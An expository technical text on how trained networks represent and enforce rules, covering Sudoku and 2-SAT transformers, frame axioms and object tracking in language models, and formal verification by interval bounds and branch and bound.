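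The group facts determine which digits are candidates for a cell, because a digit is a candidate exactly when it is absent from all three of the cell's groups, but they don't determine what the cell contains. Suppose there are 5s at row 1, column 5; at row 5, column 1; and at row 2, column 2. The top left cell has a 5 in its row, column and box, but does not hold a 5 itself. The network may gain little by gathering the cells' contents in one place, since later layers can still look up each clue at its own position. The 80% figure also isn't proof that the contents are missing, since the next layer might still recover them, as in the opposed-pair network.

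The candidate probes also turn out to be made of facts about the cell's groups, meaning its row, column and box. If the direction for "a 5 can go here" were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for each group, two cells that share only a row would have one of three parts in common, and the cosine between their directions would be 1/3. For two cells that share a row and a box, it would be 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 in layer 6, and close to zero for cells with no group in common.

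To find out whether the network uses these facts, they took 300 boards on which it was about to place a digit, such as a 5 at row 1, column 1. They ran the network on each board before and after that placement, then copied three values from the "after" run into the "before" run: the strengths of "there is a 5 in row 1", "there is a 5 in column 1" and "there is a 5 in box 1". The board in the "before" run still had no 5 in any of those groups.

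Making the change at layer 4 lowered the placement's average logit from 16.8 to −7.9. The network changed its first choice in more than 99% of cases, and in 73% its new choice was legal on the actual board. This tests whether the exclusion follows from a changed fact, as the proposed experiment with the blicket, the invented reptile, would. The exclusion did follow, which is much better evidence than consistent answers alone.

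If the other logits stay the same, changing one logit by Δ multiplies that token's odds by e^Δ, so a fall of 24.8 divides the odds by more than 50 billion. I would not credit the whole drop to the board representation, because the same patch lowered the logit by 14 at the earliest layer, well before the group facts take their stable form at layer 4. Patching unrelated directions by the same amount would show how much of the drop is a side effect. Kniazev and Fijalkow list their reliance on a single patching method as a limitation.

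### Penalties for illegal placements

The rule that no second 5 may go in row 1 has to be in the weights that connect the fact "there is a 5 in row 1" to the output. Part of that connection runs through attention heads in the middle layers. Many of these heads draw mainly on one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. A head's output lowers the logits for placing a digit in a row, column or box it covers if the digit is already there, and raises them if the digit is absent.

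Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal placements in the region the head specialises in and in a region of the same type that it does not. The odds in the table are calculated from these logits.

| Region of the disabled head | Logit change in its region | Odds multiplied by | Logit change in the other region | Odds multiplied by |
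|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | 4.2 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | 5.4 | −0.22 | 0.81 |
| Box 5 (the centre) | +0.94 | 2.6 | −0.11 | 0.90 |

A working head divides the odds of an illegal placement by between 2.6 and 5.4. If an illegal placement would have a probability of 0.1% without the head for rows 7–9, it has a probability of about 0.02% with it. The head makes illegal placements less likely but doesn't rule them out, because any other component that raises the same logit by 2 more than cancels its effect. Setting the logit to minus infinity would rule out the placement regardless of what the rest of the network did. In the suppressor network, the weight of −1 was always enough to keep "reptile" off, so a proof took only a few lines. A similar proof for the Sudoku network would need a limit on how much all the other components together can raise an illegal placement's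 logit.

Two of the three heads act on any cell in both rows 7–9 and columns 4–6. If the cell's row and column both already contain a 5, and the two heads' effects add, together they divide the odds of another 5 there by about 22. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not disable heads jointly, so whether the effects add is unknown.

The network represents the rule "no digit appears twice in any group" only as many local checks, spread across its heads. No head checks the whole rule, though some cover several groups, and more than one head covers some groups. The network could therefore, in principle, enforce the rule well in the centre box and badly in a corner. Verifying the rule would require checking all 243 combinations of group and digit, and knowing how each head selects the positions it reads from, which the study does not explain.

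### One or two neurons for each cell

The solving program fills any cell with a single remaining candidate before it tries anything else. The network has to learn this rule too, and the part of the network that applies it is far more concentrated than the penalties.

The last MLP layer has 3,456 neurons, of which 91 each respond strongly when one particular cell has exactly one candidate left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. Kniazev and Fijalkow checked 1,073,757 cases of such cells and found that in 98.8% of them, the right digit already had the highest logit of the cell's nine digits before this layer.

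Each neuron raises the logits of all nine placements in its cell, one legal and eight illegal, by nearly the same amount, about 3 per unit of activation. It has almost no effect on other cells. The neuron therefore helps determine which cell is filled, while the earlier layers determine the digit. In the 1.2% of cases where a wrong digit has the highest logit in the cell, the neuron raises that digit's logit by about as much as the correct one's.

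To confirm this, they took 1,000 boards with two such cells and disabled the neuron or neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4, which divides its odds by about 90,000, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

These neurons show that training can leave a rule in an identifiable place. For most cells, a single neuron implements the implication "if this cell has one candidate left, fill it now." But this rule governs which move to make next, and the network could break it without making an illegal move. The exclusion rule that defines Sudoku, that no digit repeats in a row, column or box, remains spread across the network.

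### A network that checks a truth table

Every Sudoku puzzle has the same rules, but each satisfiability problem has its own set, and the task is to determine whether they can all hold at once. In 2-SAT, rules are written as clauses of the form "this or that", where each side is a variable or its negation. For example, "not both A and B" becomes "not A or not B", "if A then B" becomes "not A or B", and "exactly one of A and B" becomes two clauses, "A or B" and "not A or not B". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true.

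Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, worked out how a two-layer transformer classifies formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They trained it on 1.2 million formulas, each with ten clauses and at most five variables. It classified each formula in a single pass and was right on 99.76% of new ones.

The first layer groups the symbols into clauses. At the second variable of each clause, the layer's attention head attends mainly to that symbol and the one before it, which gives that position a vector for the whole clause. The second layer attends almost entirely to these ten positions.

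The second layer's MLP tests all 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments of the five variables in parallel. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer. Each of these 34 tends to fire when the formula is satisfied by one particular assignment, or by one of a few. For example, one neuron fires mainly for formulas that hold when the first variable is true and the other four are false.

Palumbo and colleagues show how a neuron could check whether a particular assignment satisfies a formula. The neuron starts with a positive total and receives a large negative contribution from every clause whose literals are both false under that assignment, so it stays on only if the formula contains no such clause. The trained neurons are less tidy than this. Some respond to several assignments, and some become less active when another assignment also satisfies the formula.

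The last step is roughly a logical OR over the 34 neurons. The second layer's attention lowers the "satisfiable" logit by a fairly constant amount, always less than 6, and each neuron raises it by at least 2.9 per unit of activation. One very active neuron or several moderately active ones are therefore enough to change the answer to "satisfiable".

### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation like this is a small program that parses the clauses, evaluates the assignments and combines the results with "or". Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms for deciding whether such a program describes a network. To apply them, an analyst must specify how to translate activations into the program's symbols and back.

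The table gives the share of formulas on which each requirement failed. The figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

| Requirement | Parsing | Neurons | Final "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from the start, the program reaches the same state as the network after this step | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Given the network's own previous state, this step of the program gives the same result | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
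| Replacing the network up to and including this step with the program leaves the answer unchanged | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Replacing only this step leaves the answer unchanged | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

The test found no failures in 80,000 formulas, and the 0.004% is the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives for that result. Yet replacing the network's parsing step with the program's changed up to 4.18% of answers. The program passes on one standard vector per clause, while the network's vectors contain further details, such as traces of earlier clauses, that evidently affect some answers. A perfect match in one direction therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses information the program lacks.

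The 18.2% failure rate makes the program look less accurate than it is, because a formula counts as a failure if the program is wrong about whether even one of the 34 neurons is on or off. If such errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce the 18.2%.

These figures come from describing the neurons with small decision trees, which can include conditions such as "satisfied by this assignment but not by that one". Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron has a list of assignments and fires if any of them satisfies the formula. This description predicted the neurons less accurately, with a failure rate of 30.9%, but preserved the answers better, with a failure rate of 0.29% instead of 1.28%.

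The reason is probably that the simple lists together include all 32 assignments, so any satisfiable formula activates at least one neuron. The trees fit each neuron more closely, but no tree fires for true-false-true-false-false or true-true-true-false-true. If a formula's only solution is one of these two assignments, the program with trees classifies it as unsatisfiable. Some of the "but not" conditions cause the same error for other formulas.

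Because the simple lists cover every assignment, the program built from them is a perfect 2-SAT solver for formulas of this size. It can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, so its 0.29% disagreement rate is essentially the network's own error rate. This explanation matches the network's answers best, but it predicts none of the network's mistakes, so a compliance check that relied on it alone would miss them all.

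Palumbo and colleagues also had to adjust how they translated the program's results back into activations. The program treats a neuron as on if its activation exceeds 0.5, but they set "on" neurons to 2 in the network. When they used 0.5 for both, up to 24.9% of the answers changed for the trees and 13.5% for the lists. "On" and "off" leave out how strongly a neuron fires, which matters when the network adds up several moderate signals.

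Testing steps one at a time can miss errors that build up. In another experiment, 1% of the clauses in the program's parsing step were deliberately replaced with random ones. The tests that isolate the later steps gave the same results as before. But when the whole program was run from the start, disagreement on the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%. All of these tests use random formulas, so they estimate how often an explanation fails and cannot show that it never does.

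### Learned solvers and a compiled one

Checking every assignment is practical for five variables but not for twenty, which have 1,048,576 assignments. With one neuron per assignment, a layer of 512 neurons could handle at most nine variables. Efficient methods for 2-SAT avoid enumerating assignments, but nothing in this network's training required it to learn one. The method it learned is correct for the formulas it saw but would not extend to larger ones.

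Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, built a transformer by hand for 3-SAT, a harder problem in which each clause has three variables or negated variables. Over multiple passes, the transformer writes out guesses for the variables, derives what follows from them and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

The main operation is a sum of products. Suppose a clause is "A or not B or C", and the solver has so far set A to false and B to true. The clause has a 1 for each statement it contains, and the current assignment has a 1 for each statement that could still be true.

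| | A | B | C | not A | not B | not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Could still be true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, so only one part of the clause can still be true, and C must be true. A total of 0 would mean the clause is already false and the solver has to backtrack. Attention can closely approximate this calculation for all clauses at once.

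Pan and colleagues proved that, for any chosen maximum number of variables and clauses, a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer can solve every 3-SAT formula within those limits. They then wrote a compiler that turns such a design into weights. The model they compiled for formulas with up to 20 variables was correct on all 102,000 test formulas. The proven upper limit for 20 variables is 42 million steps, but the model needed fewer than 500 on the test formulas.

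They also trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, on 500,000 written-out solutions of the same kind. On new formulas with as many variables as those in training, these models were right at least 99% of the time. Their accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables, even though the training data included all 20 variable names.

A model can reach the right answer through invalid steps. One model answered 99.81% of the formulas in one test correctly, but only 86.06% of its solutions were valid at every step. Checking only the final answers would have missed nearly all of the solutions with invalid steps.

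The compiled model shows that a transformer can contain a general method for checking constraints, for problems up to a fixed size, with a known purpose for each weight, but it provides little evidence about what training will produce. The comparison with the 2-SAT network is also uneven, because that network had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

### Learning a case that training never showed

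A network that learns from examples has to fill in the cases its examples leave out. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a transformer could fill in one missing case correctly when similarity to the known cases suggested the wrong answer.

The task was to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time. Each cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by excluding every cell with that pattern from the loss.

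Suppose the hidden pattern is 101, whose correct output is 0. The most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, each differ from it by one digit and have an output of 1. Changing any one digit reverses the output, so a method that copies the most similar known cases must give the wrong output for the hidden pattern. Gray proves this for several standard methods.

The hidden entry is missing from the direct evidence, but it can still be inferred from its effect on other cells. If the network predicts 1 where the correct value is 0, that error changes the three cells that depend on the entry at the next step, and the loss includes most of those cells. Two steps of the sequence always contained enough information to work out the hidden values.

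In short training runs, a two-layer transformer recovered the hidden entry in only 8 of 80 attempts. Gray then trained for more than four times as long on the six patterns for which every attempt had failed, and 47 of 60 attempts succeeded. All ten attempts succeeded for four of the patterns, but only three did for 000 and four for 111. Some of the failed networks had learned a different rule.

Success depended heavily on how the error signal reached the hidden entries. On a related rule with 32 entries, eight of them hidden, all ten attempts succeeded when the network's predicted probabilities were the input for its next prediction. Only one in ten succeeded when Gray first rounded the predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when the network predicted a single step. Language models don't normally train on their own predictions like this, because each prediction in pretraining starts from the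 actual preceding text.

A second experiment used ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations on whole numbers, with one of the 49 possible pairs of operations left out. The network's accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method, and ranged from 9% to 73% depending on the pair. This is good evidence that transformers can do more than copy similar examples, though it does little to show that they do so reliably enough to obey a rule.

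The result also suggests that a network will get an unseen case right by more than luck when something in the training data depends on that case.

### From puzzles to language models

These networks were favourable cases for finding constraint checks. Almost every token in a Sudoku solution depends on the rules, and the network saw millions of solutions, several times each. A language model's training text rarely depends on whether something can be both a mammal and a reptile, so there is much less pressure to learn a separate check for it. The researchers also knew in advance which facts to look for. Sudoku has 243, one for each digit in each row, column or box, but nobody has a complete list of the categories in a language model, let alone of the pairs that exclude each other.

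Another Sudoku network may work differently. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one architecture on one type of puzzle, and Wen and colleagues found that their bracket networks differed greatly between training runs.

The closest work on language models concerns rules stated in the prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families on one- and two-step symbolic problems. It found that the models work in distinct phases, collect information at tokens that mark boundaries, and use specialised attention heads, whose roles it confirmed with interventions. But the computations inside the MLP layers remain largely unexplained. The 2-SAT network performs its evaluation in its MLP layers, and the attention patterns alone did not reveal it.

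Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they work, may widen as models grow. Researchers have not yet found anything in a large language model for stored rules such as "nothing is both a mammal and a reptile" that is as specific as the Sudoku network's head for the centre box.

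## Frame axioms: keeping track of what an action leaves unchanged

The frame axiom is one kind of rule for which researchers have traced part of a mechanism in larger language models. This mechanism violates the axiom in a predictable set of cases.

### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Their language, the situation calculus, attaches every changeable fact to a situation, and each action leads from one situation to the next. A programmer describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and by its effects. For example, removing a jar from Box 2 requires the jar to be in Box 2, and the effect is that the jar is no longer there.

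This description allows a clock that is also in Box 2 either to stay there or to vanish. A frame axiom rules out the second outcome by stating that if the clock is in Box 2 and someone removes the jar, the clock is still in Box 2. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a great many of these axioms are needed, and this is the frame problem. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of an object's colour, which doesn't change when someone opens a door or goes for a walk, or when Canada elects a new prime minister.

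Ansari (1995), in *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models*, puts the number of axioms at about 2 × A × F, for A actions and F changeable facts. The 2 is there because true facts have to stay true and false ones have to stay false. With 100 objects and seven boxes, there are 700 facts of the form "object x is in box b". There are 1,400 actions, since someone can put each object into each box or remove it. That gives

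2 × 1,400 × 700 = 1,960,000

Each action changes one fact in one direction, so 1,400 of these axioms would be false and 1,958,600 remain. Describing the effects takes only 1,400 statements.

Variables shorten the list of axioms. For example, "Removing x from b leaves y in c, unless y is x and c is b" covers 489,300 of them in one line. But the programmer still has to think of and write a line for each kind of action and each kind of fact.

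Early solutions assumed that as little as possible changes. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), these required very complex logics and still missed some intuitive conclusions. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution in ordinary logic. For each fact, the programmer lists the actions that make it true and the actions that make it false, and assumes that both lists are complete. The result is a *successor-state axiom*. For the boxes, it is:

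x is in b after the action if and only if the action was "put x in b", or x was in b before and the action was not "remove x from b".

This one line replaces all the frame axioms about boxes, because "the action was not" covers every other action, including elections.

The axiom applies only when the action is possible. Bacchus and colleagues also point out that it assumes no constraints between facts in the same situation. Suppose there is a mutual exclusion constraint that an object can be in only one box at a time. Putting the apple in Box 1 then also takes it out of Box 0. The axiom above omits this effect and would leave the apple in both boxes, so the programmer has to add "put x in another box" to the actions that make "x is in this box" false.

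Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of writing the axioms down from the problem of computing with them. Reiter solved the first, but a program that reasons in logic must still derive, after every action, that each unaffected fact persists. Ordinary software avoids this work by keeping the 700 facts in a table and overwriting one entry, which leaves the other 699 unchanged.

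Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how to tell which facts are relevant to a decision. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models on this question by asking them which of ten facts about a city matter for a trip to the library. A model could do well on this test and still lose track of what an action leaves unchanged.

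### What a transformer copies

A transformer's residual connections pass a vector unchanged through any layer that adds nothing to it, but only from layer to layer at a single position in the text. Events in a story are described at successive positions, and only attention carries information from one position to another. Residual connections alone therefore don't act as a table whose entries persist from one event to the next.

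The residual connection also copies numbers regardless of what they mean. If a vector wrongly records that the jar is in Box 2, the connection copies the error to the next layer just as it would copy a correct record. A frame axiom, unlike a residual connection, is a claim about jars and boxes and can be false.

Attention in a standard language model never draws on later positions, so the activations at "the jar is in Box 2" are the same whether or not a later sentence removes the jar. This nearly reverses McCarthy and Hayes's difficulty, because old facts remain available by default and the hard part is cancelling the right one when the model answers.

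Some newer architectures have something closer to a table. A Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix and updates it at every token. If the matrix doesn't decay between tokens, a full-strength write uses the simplest formula for editing one fact in a model's weights, but the network applies it to this matrix as it processes text. If training also gives different facts perpendicular keys, writing one fact leaves the others unchanged, as a frame axiom would require.

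*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested networks with 275 million parameters on lists of assignments to variables, such as "a is 8" followed by "a is 38". The networks were trained on lists of up to 256 assignments. Gated DeltaNets tracked overwritten variables perfectly even after 64,000 assignments, while transformers began to fail just beyond the training length or at about ten times it, depending on how they represented position. This fits the account of the matrix, but it doesn't show that the trained networks used perpendicular keys.

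### Facts gathered on request

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how pretrained transformers handle this kind of problem in plain English. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, chosen from a list of 100 objects. Up to 12 operations follow, each putting objects into a box, removing them or moving them to another box. The prompt ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model completes without writing out any reasoning.

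A model could update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could wait for the query and then collect the information about the queried box. To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". The table shows the probes' accuracy for CodeLlama-13B on objects that the prompt mentions.

| Probe | Question | Chance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
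| Global | Which box is this object in, if any? | about 0.12 | below 0.3 |
| Local | Is this object in the box the query names? | about 0.5 | near 0.9 |

The model seems to gather facts about one box when the query arrives rather than keep an up-to-date record of all seven. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the global probes choose among eight answers and the local probes between two. The local figure also overstates how well the local probes work. They detected 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were.

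The final token may also be the wrong place to look for a complete record, since by then the model needs only one box's contents. But the global probes did no better at the full stop after the last operation, before the query began. Other probes predicted a single box's current contents at the point where an operation named that box, but only 13% of the objects they predicted were in the box. A record could still exist in a form that linear probes can't read.

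The model also didn't seem to work through the operations one layer at a time. If it had, a box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they weren't. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from three kinds of behavioural experiment, in which models relied on the visible prompt and did not maintain a hidden state of their own.

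Gathering works well for objects placed in a box. Attention heads use the box number in the query to find earlier phrases with the same number, pass on the positions of the objects in those phrases, and copy those objects to the output. Removal is harder because a search for everything mentioned with Box 2 also finds a jar that someone took out of it.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

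To see how the model leaves the jar out, Tang and colleagues added a removal to a prompt and measured how the logits changed. Most objects' logits rose, perhaps because another sentence about objects makes any object a more likely continuation. The removed object's logit rose much less, so the object fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, it also fell somewhat, but less, when the removal was from a box other than the one in the query.

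Tang and colleagues then trained probes to tell, for each of the 700 object-box pairs, whether the object had never been in the box, was there now or had been removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". The researchers erased this information, which they call a "remove tag", at one place at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no effect on whether the model named the jar, so only the tag on the object seems to affect the answer.

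This matters because the model processes "jar" before it reaches "2", the number of the box the removal concerns, so the tag cannot depend on that number. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, Box 3 contains a jar and another pill, and the prompt continues "Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the".

- By the successor-state axiom, a pill was in Box 3 before, and the action was not "remove the pill from Box 3", so the pill is still there. The correct answer is the jar and the pill.
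- In the model, the early layers attach a remove tag to "pill" in the removal sentence, before the number 0 appears.
- At the final "the", attention heads look for objects that go with Box 3 and raise the logits of both "jar" and "pill".
- The tag reduces the logit of "pill" relative to "jar", although it came from a sentence about Box 0. If the effect is strong enough, the model names only the jar.

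Tang and colleagues have not found which heads read the tag, so the last step is less certain than the others. They found the same drop in ranking for removals from other boxes in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested. Two of these models had no special training on code, so code training is probably not the cause.

A global tag breaks only axioms of the form "removing x from b leaves x in c", where b and c are different boxes. There are 700 × 6 = 4,200 of these, about 0.2% of the 1,958,600 axioms. Axioms about other objects still hold, so removing the jar leaves the clock where it was.

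The original benchmark, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023, has no cases where deleting an object from every box gives a different result from deleting it only from the right one. No two boxes hold the same kind of object, and every removal names the box that the object is in, so a model with a perfect global tag would score 100%.

### Three tests that the benchmark left out

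Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three new situations in which a global tag should cause errors. The failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model wrongly left out the object. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the single most effective layer made the model include the object.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B failed | Repaired |
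|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a pill from one box when another box also has one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Remove a peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The test with two pills is the clearest because the removal is possible, the sentence identifies the pill by its box, and a frame axiom determines the answer. Some of the omissions could have another cause, since CodeLlama-13B often lists only part of a box's contents even when nobody has removed anything. Multiplying the failure rate by the repair rate gives the share of all prompts on which the tag appears to have caused the failure, about 41% for CodeLlama-13B and 20% for Llama-3.1-70B.

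The second test has the highest failure rates, but they are harder to interpret. Ansari's axioms allow someone to remove an object from a container only if the container holds it. "Remove the hat from Box 0" is impossible when the hat is in Box 3, so the successor-state axiom doesn't apply and the logic doesn't determine the outcome. A person might ignore the instruction, or might assume that the speaker meant Box 3 and remove the hat from there. A model that leaves out the hat could be doing the latter, although the repairs suggest that the tag was often the reason.

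The third test concerns an effect, not a frame axiom, because putting the peach in Box 0 makes it true that the peach is there, whatever happened before. To pass, the model has to account for which operation came last. Erasing the tag doesn't provide information about that order, which is probably why it repaired only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures. Llama-3.1-70B almost always passed this test, so its 50% repair rate is based on only about three failures.

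Some prompts in the first test succeed, which couldn't happen if the tag always decided the answer. The tag evidently competes with other contributions to the logits, as the penalties for illegal placements do in the Sudoku network. Tang and colleagues also found signs of a mechanism specific to the box, but it was too weak to override the tag reliably.

The repair is evidence about the cause, but it wouldn't work as a general fix. Tang and colleagues applied it only to prompts they already knew had failed. Erasing the tag on every prompt would also bring back objects that really are gone.

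### Networks that learn to track state

Transformers can learn to track a changing state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, where the models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. The models learned to do this perfectly for sequences up to roughly the training length, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

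Using probes and interventions, Li and colleagues found evidence of two methods. In the first, the first layer combines neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, the second combines pairs of those pairs, and so on, so after n layers a position holds the combined effect of the last 2ⁿ rearrangements. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128. The second method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then finds the right order among the rest in a way similar to the first method. Models using the first method usually did better on longer sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the order one step at a time.

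Two differences from the box task probably matter. Training in this experiment penalised a wrong order after every step, whereas ordinary text rarely depends on the full contents of every box. Tang and colleagues suspect that names matter too. Their prompts name the object in each operation, so a model can find most answers by searching for mentions. A rearrangement such as "swap the first and fourth" doesn't name the objects it moves, so searching for names wouldn't help.

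The task also makes frame axioms unnecessary. Li and colleagues write that swap as 42315, which gives every object's position after the swap, including the three that don't move. A model that learns what each rearrangement does therefore also learns what it leaves unchanged. By contrast, "Remove the pill from Box 0" doesn't mention the pill in Box 3, so the model has to infer that it stays there. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

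### Stronger models and written reasoning

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on a new benchmark, StateBench. In one of its formats, people move between rooms. All four models did well when each sentence named the new room, as in "Alice enters the canteen". On two harder kinds of update, adding to a value and swapping two values, their performance fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

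In the easy version, Alice has to stay in the canteen while other people move around, but a model can answer by finding the last sentence that moves Alice, without tracking anyone else. For "Alice moves to Carol's current location", the model has to work out where Carol was at that moment, which may depend on where someone else was earlier. In a typical sequence of overwritten values, changing a value could alter the final result at only about 8% of the steps, compared with about 75% for increments or swaps.

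The main difficulty for these models seems to be following long chains of changes rather than remembering what stayed the same. But StateBench contains no removals, so it can't show whether any of the four models has a global remove tag. The two-pill test would be easy to run on them.

Writing out the reasoning should help. In CodeLlama-13B, the removal signal at the box number weakens as the list of operations grows. The model could use this signal to remove an object from the right box only. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps helps because each step involves less text. A model can also write down the contents of every box after each action, so that the next step needs only the latest list of contents.

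This makes persistence depend on copying, which can go wrong. *ProRAC* (2025), which has language models update a written state action by action, reports that objects unrelated to an action sometimes changed, and that objects the action should have changed sometimes stayed the same. Even if a model writes each box's contents correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 50% chance of rewriting the contents of seven boxes after each of 100 actions without a mistake.

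A written list is easier to check than a tag in the activations. An ordinary program can apply the successor-state axiom to each list and compare the result with the next list. This would catch an error such as a pill vanishing from Box 3 when someone empties Box 0. But the program checks only the lists the model has written, and it needs a formal description of every action.

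## Proving that a rule holds for every input

A program that checks a model's written steps catches a violation only after the model has produced it. Formal verification tries to determine beforehand whether any input in a whole set can lead to a violation. Given a network f with fixed weights, a set X of inputs and a rule about the outputs, the task is to prove that f(x) obeys the rule for every x in X, or to produce a counterexample, which is an x in X for which it doesn't.

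Programs for this task, called verifiers, usually search for a counterexample. The rule is proved if the search establishes that none exists (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking that none exists is harder, because X usually contains far too many inputs to try.

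The opposed-pair network is small enough to verify by hand. X is the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The rule is that y₁ and y₂ are never both positive. A person can easily see that this network follows the rule, but verification requires a method that also works on networks nobody understands.

### Bounding the outputs

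The method that requires the least computation is interval bounds. The verifier calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, one layer at a time. The lowest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. ReLU changes this range to 0 to 1. The second unit has the same range, so the intervals allow both outputs to reach 1 at once, and the proof fails.

The rule still holds, because the first output reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. Intervals treat the two outputs as independent, and the resulting error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's work between two GPUs, which forced them to use intervals for some intermediate bounds. In image classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, this shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

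Linear bounds keep more of the connection, because each limit is a weighted sum of the original inputs instead of a fixed number. ReLU has a bend at 0, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If a unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the opposed-pair network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Putting in the two totals gives

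y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

y₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

and adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. The outputs can't both be 1, or even both 0.6, but the bounds still allow both to be 0.5. This is closer to a proof but not yet one. A method called α-CROWN tightens linear bounds by searching for the best λ for each neuron. That wouldn't help here, because λ affects only the lower line.

Interval and linear bounds are *sound*, meaning they never prove a false rule, but *incomplete*, meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

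### Splitting into cases

A ReLU unit passes its total on unchanged if the total is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so the unit is linear once the sign of its total is known. *Branch and bound* picks a unit whose total could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases.

- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, then x₂ − x₁ is zero or less, so y₂ is 0.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then y₁ is 0.

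Every input belongs to one of these cases, and the rule holds in both, which completes the proof.

The first case works only if the verifier tracks that x₂ − x₁ is the negative of x₁ − x₂. Intervals can't use the assumption that x₁ is at least x₂, because each input can still take any value from 0 to 1. Cutting the input square into smaller squares doesn't fix this, because x₁ and x₂ have the same range in any square on the diagonal, so intervals always allow both outputs to be positive there. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid proves the rule in every square except the 1,000 on the diagonal, and a finer grid leaves more squares unproved. But the 1,000 by 1,000 grid does prove a slightly weaker rule, that the outputs are never both above 0.001.

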